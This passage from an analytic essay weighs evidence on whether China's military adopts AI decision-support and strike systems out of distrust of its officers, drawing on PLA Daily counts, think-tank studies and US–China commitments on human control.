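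Such stories call for some caution. In *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, Jia examined an earlier article in the same newspaper about a Chinese "military AI" and found no such system in the underlying research paper. The researchers had only asked commercial chatbots a question.

If the reports about the battalion agent are right, it fits the part of the distrust argument about officers' weaknesses, but not the part about keeping decisions at the top. The agent sorts incoming reports, which might well compensate for some commanders' inability to judge a situation, one of the weaknesses listed in the "Five Incapables" slogan. But the PLA is giving it to a battalion commander, who would presumably become better able to decide for himself. Leaders who wanted to keep decisions at the top would have less reason to give it to him.

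The PLA is also using AI to train its people. In an October article in *PLA Daily*, Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) described how a Rocket Force brigade had upgraded its simulator so that AI plays the enemy. In the exercise they watched, an unidentified aircraft approached at 1,000 meters. The commander judged the threat and ordered his units to the highest state of readiness. When jamming failed, software on a weapons vehicle corrected the aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement. Afterwards the system showed which teams had reacted slowly, whereas scoring had previously been based partly on impressions. The change in scoring might reflect some distrust of officers' assessments, but the commander still gives the orders, and the brigade uses the results to improve its people.

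Other systems are harder to classify. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives found procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The article does not explain what the models would do there. Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an algorithm on the frigate *Qinzhou* that reveals blind spots during air defense. "Decision support" can also mean something far from combat, as in Zhao's *AI-powered medical train debuts at China-Laos joint humanitarian rescue exercise* (2026), where it refers to software that helps a medical train receive casualties.

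None of these systems is known to take a decision away from an officer. The closest candidate is the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms maker Norinco. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (New America, 2025), by Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham, describes a PLA exercise in which the system sent out drones, modeled the battlefield from their data, tracked targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. Defense One (2025) reports that Norinco showed the system at the 2024 Zhuhai air show along with nine other new combat systems, so some of this account may be marketing.

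That sequence includes choosing what to hit, which a commander would normally do or approve, and it is unclear from the description whether anyone approved the strikes. If nobody did, the need for speed would be a more likely reason than distrust. A target that survives the first strike may move within minutes, which would be reason enough to automate the second.

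## What the Chinese military says about AI and commanders

Chinese officers and military academics have argued in print since 2016 about how much of a commander's job a machine could do. They seldom mention distrust of officers. Those who expect machines to take over usually say that war will become too fast for people, and many of the others doubt that the machines are good enough.

### After AlphaGo

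Kania quotes a Chinese commentary that compares Go to war, with the board as the battlefield and the player as the commander. If the comparison holds, a program that beats the best players might also be able to plan a campaign. Chen Hanghui and other writers predicted a battlefield "singularity", and PLA Daily published an article on whether AI would replace commanders. The Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command and planning.

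Others were more careful. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the commission's science and technology body, thought the highest form of intelligence would combine humans and machines. A week after AlphaGo beat China's champion, Ke Jie, in the spring of 2017, Zhu (2017) asked in *AI and the next revolution in military defense* how to handle the security problems that AI might cause if militaries used it inappropriately. Zhu is a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, so these worries came from inside the military as well as from foreign critics.

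### Replace the commander or assist him?

In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the research organization CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) read 52 articles that Chinese official media published between October 2017 and December 2020, more than two thirds of them from PLA Daily. Most of the writers wanted humans to stay in command. Some drew on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Others thought machines could handle the science of war but not the art. One argued that no machine could imitate the flexible tactics the PLA had used to beat stronger enemies. Two writers noted that AI can master Go, but that combat involves incomplete information and unfamiliar situations.

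A minority expected machines to replace people eventually, because future war would be too fast and complicated for the human brain. One article predicted that the roles would reverse, with humans supporting the machines' decisions.

The writers disagreed most about the lower levels of command. One wanted "commanders at all levels" to make decisions personally and issue orders. Two others would have people choose targets and assign missions, and leave reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment to the weapons. A leadership that distrusted its junior officers might well prefer the second arrangement. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article proposing that AI make up for the kind of failings listed in the "Five Incapables", the PLA's slogan about officers who cannot judge situations or make decisions.

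That absence is some evidence against Kania's argument. PLA Daily had used the slogan for years and published plenty about AI, so its writers could discuss both openly and would have broken no obvious taboo by connecting them. Still, 52 articles is a small sample, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found them by searching for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", which may have favored essays about the future over complaints about today's officers. The absence is also much weaker evidence about distrust of officers' loyalty than about distrust of their skill, because a writer in an official newspaper can hardly propose AI as protection against disloyal generals.

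The evidence supports Kania a little more on centralization. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, by two analysts linked to an American defense think tank, reports that Chinese theorists expect collaboration between humans and machines to greatly improve the PLA's centralized decision-making. It isn't clear whether "centralized" is the theorists' word or the analysts', and the analysts call these writings "not authoritative". Command is a popular subject, however. NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the Pentagon's National Defense University, counted 370 PLA Daily articles from 2023, of which 40 pointed to military decision-making as a use for AI and 27 pointed to unmanned weapons.

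Bresnick's study for CSET covers 59 articles on obstacles to military AI, published from 2020 to 2022, mostly in specialist journals. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, and most of the other authors worked in the defense industry or at civilian universities. Many of these authors had little trust in the technology. Several worried that people would not believe a recommendation that the software could not explain. Others feared losing control of a system and escalating a war by accident, or doubted that AI could tell combatants from civilians. Some noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. Bresnick did not count how many authors wanted AI to replace commanders and how many wanted it to assist them.

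Chinese military writers' complaints about data are the biggest problem for the distrust argument. The PLA has gone so long without a war that it has little combat data for training AI, and some of these writers think its exercises lack the scale and intensity to fill the gap. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy add that the military records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. If officers' inexperience is a reason to want AI, the AI will have the same weakness, because it has no recent war to learn from either. AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because Go has fixed rules, but a war simulator has only the rules its designers thought of.

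Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for RAND. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Two authors from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command described software that would take a list of targets, compare the available weapons and assign the strikes itself, which is much of what a commander and his staff do now. They presented it as a faster and more precise way to strike, and Wang and colleagues report no complaint from them about the people who do this work now. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions in this way, and no evidence that the PLA had put it into practice.

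Other writers in the RAND survey wanted better officers. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that an AI model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users must ask the right questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable. PLA authors proposed standard AI courses and a library of practice cases. They worried about hallucinations and "information cocoons", in which a commander overlooks anything the software has not shown him. An officer who cannot judge a situation will probably not notice either problem, which supports Kania's caution that the PLA's human weaknesses could hinder its use of AI.

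Wang and colleagues ask whether the PLA will use more advanced AI to address "self-assessed shortcomings" in its commanding officers, and they think this could be an attractive way to speed up reform. But they leave the question to future research and cite no PLA author who proposes using AI this way. Because they could read only the abstracts or summaries of some articles, they may have missed a passing remark, though they were less likely to miss a proposal that was central to an article.

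### Lim's count of PLA Daily

Lim used far more text, starting with more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. He used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control, then searched their full text for combinations of words and phrases, such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility". He did not sort the articles by hand, and he cautions that his numbers measure how often the newspaper uses certain wording and do not replace a close reading of each article.

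| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Link AI to command | not given | not given | roughly 3 times |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

Lim writes that the more the paper discusses intelligent warfare, the more often it insists on a human at the end of the chain. The total number of such affirmations did rise, but barely faster than the number of articles on AI and command. If those articles exactly tripled, the share affirming the commander's authority grew by about 13 percent in seven years, and since Lim says they "roughly" tripled, it may not have grown at all. As a share of all articles on AI, affirmations rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The counts therefore suggest a steady official line more than a growing insistence. The line held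 even as AI improved enormously and Xi removed most of his top commanders.

Lim found almost no support in these articles for the substitution thesis, the *Foreign Affairs* argument that AI could make up for weak officers. When PLA Daily's writers discuss who should have authority, they say AI should process information and propose options, and the commander should decide. Their usual reason is responsibility. A 2025 article argues that only a human commander can bear the risks of war and answer for the result. Lim found this kind of operational language well over 20 times as often as language about Party control, though he warns that in a Party army a professional argument can also serve a political purpose.

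Lim gives no count of articles that take the other side, and his method may hide some of them. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite three 2019 PLA Daily articles, by Li Minghai, Chai Shan and He Lei, both for the view that war will still need people and for predictions that machines will replace people in at least some roles. Li, for instance, expected neural networks to take people "out of the loop". A keyword search could easily record such an article as an affirmation and miss the prediction.

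A larger problem is that PLA Daily's formula, "the commander decides," does not specify which commander. The formula allows a theater commander to use software for skip-echelon command, because a human commander still makes the final decision even though the software has taken over much of his subordinates' work. It also allows a weak commander to approve whatever his software recommends. Lim's evidence is strong against the idea that the PLA openly plans to do without commanders, but much weaker against the version of Kania's argument in which senior commanders use AI to rely less on junior ones.

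PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without authorization. Lim therefore treats its articles as evidence of the position the PLA has committed itself to, and does not claim to know what officers privately believe.

Lim also accepts that Xi may be trying to substitute AI for officers' judgment. If so, Lim thinks Xi is imposing this on the PLA against its stated position, as a "wager" that technology can offset the damage from his own system of control. This is possible, but it is hard to treat the newspaper's position as independent of Xi's, because he chairs the commission that publishes it. If he meant to rely less on his officers, he might still find it useful to keep telling them that they were irreplaceable. The newspaper would print the same articles if the PLA meant what it said, so the counts don't show which explanation is right.

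### Frightened officers and false reports

Lim's second objection is that substituting AI for officers would work badly even if Xi wanted it. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that everything is going well. If the PLA's software relies on their reports, it will repeat their errors, and its output may look more objective than it is. Lim credits other analysts with the point that purges encourage false reporting, and extends it to AI.

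In March 2025 FPRI made a similar argument about intelligence officers who hold back bad news, warning that China could enter a war over Taiwan overconfident. It compared this to Russia's miscalculation in Ukraine. Lim is more concerned with the PLA's reports about itself and is more specific about which software they would affect.

The systems exposed to false reporting are decision-support tools that use readiness assessments, logistics data or personnel records. If a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 vehicles are ready when only 60 are, planning software that accepts the figure might give the brigade a task that needs 80. A human planner with the same report could make the same mistake, so false reporting is not by itself a reason to prefer people. But an experienced chief of staff might know that this brigade always exaggerates, and call someone to check. The objection is therefore most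 serious if the PLA uses software in place of experienced staff, as the substitution thesis suggests it might.

Systems that work mainly from sensor data, such as targeting, image recognition and undersea tracking, largely avoid the problem. Officers' fear doesn't change a satellite image of a ship. Most of the targeting requests in CSET's wish-list study were for systems of this kind, so the objection doesn't apply to much of what the PLA wants to buy. The shortage of realistic combat data that Bresnick's sources describe can still affect sensor systems, but fear doesn't cause that shortage.

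False reporting could even give leaders a reason to want more AI. Leaders who suspect their officers of inflating results might prefer machines that measure performance directly, like the Rocket Force simulator that shows which teams reacted slowly. Kania did not make this argument, but distrust could plausibly lead to greater use of AI in this way, and Lim's objection does not rule it out.

There is decent evidence that the PLA has a problem with false reporting. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. It has also discussed the data that AI needs in some 340 articles since 2018. One of these warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets.

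Lim found no article asking whether the purges might lead officers to corrupt the data behind military AI. He suggests that the PLA's writers may not have seen the connection or may be unable to publish it. The second explanation seems more likely to be at least partly right, since such an article would have to blame Xi's own campaign. Lim points out that in either case the PLA could not openly debate the problem or train against it, although it might still do so in classified work.

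Neither Lim nor FPRI documents a false report that reached a military AI system. Lim's statement that every inflated readiness report "becomes training data" goes further than his evidence, because nobody outside the PLA knows which records its developers use. The objection is a good reason to expect some of these tools to work poorly, but it is not evidence that Xi has decided against them, since leaders often buy systems that don't work well.

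### Promises to other governments

China has made some narrow international commitments about human control. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it showed interest in banning only those that operate without any human control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan think this position would permit the vast majority of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

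The most recent commitment is broader but much vaguer. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward in a television interview that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the agreement as covering major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

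These statements are weak evidence of what the PLA will build. Foreign governments cannot easily inspect the software in a Chinese headquarters, and "involved" could describe a general who studies a plan for an hour or a sergeant who presses a button when prompted. An agreement reported from one American official's remarks is even weaker evidence, because China can later say it understood the conversation differently.

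The nuclear commitment is easier to believe, because Xi would probably act the same way without it. A leader who distrusts his officers will want to decide for himself whether to use nuclear weapons, and has little reason to give that decision to a machine. This fits Kania's counter-argument, but it concerns the one decision that almost any leader would keep. None of these commitments would stop the PLA from using decision support or limit how far a commander could rely on it.
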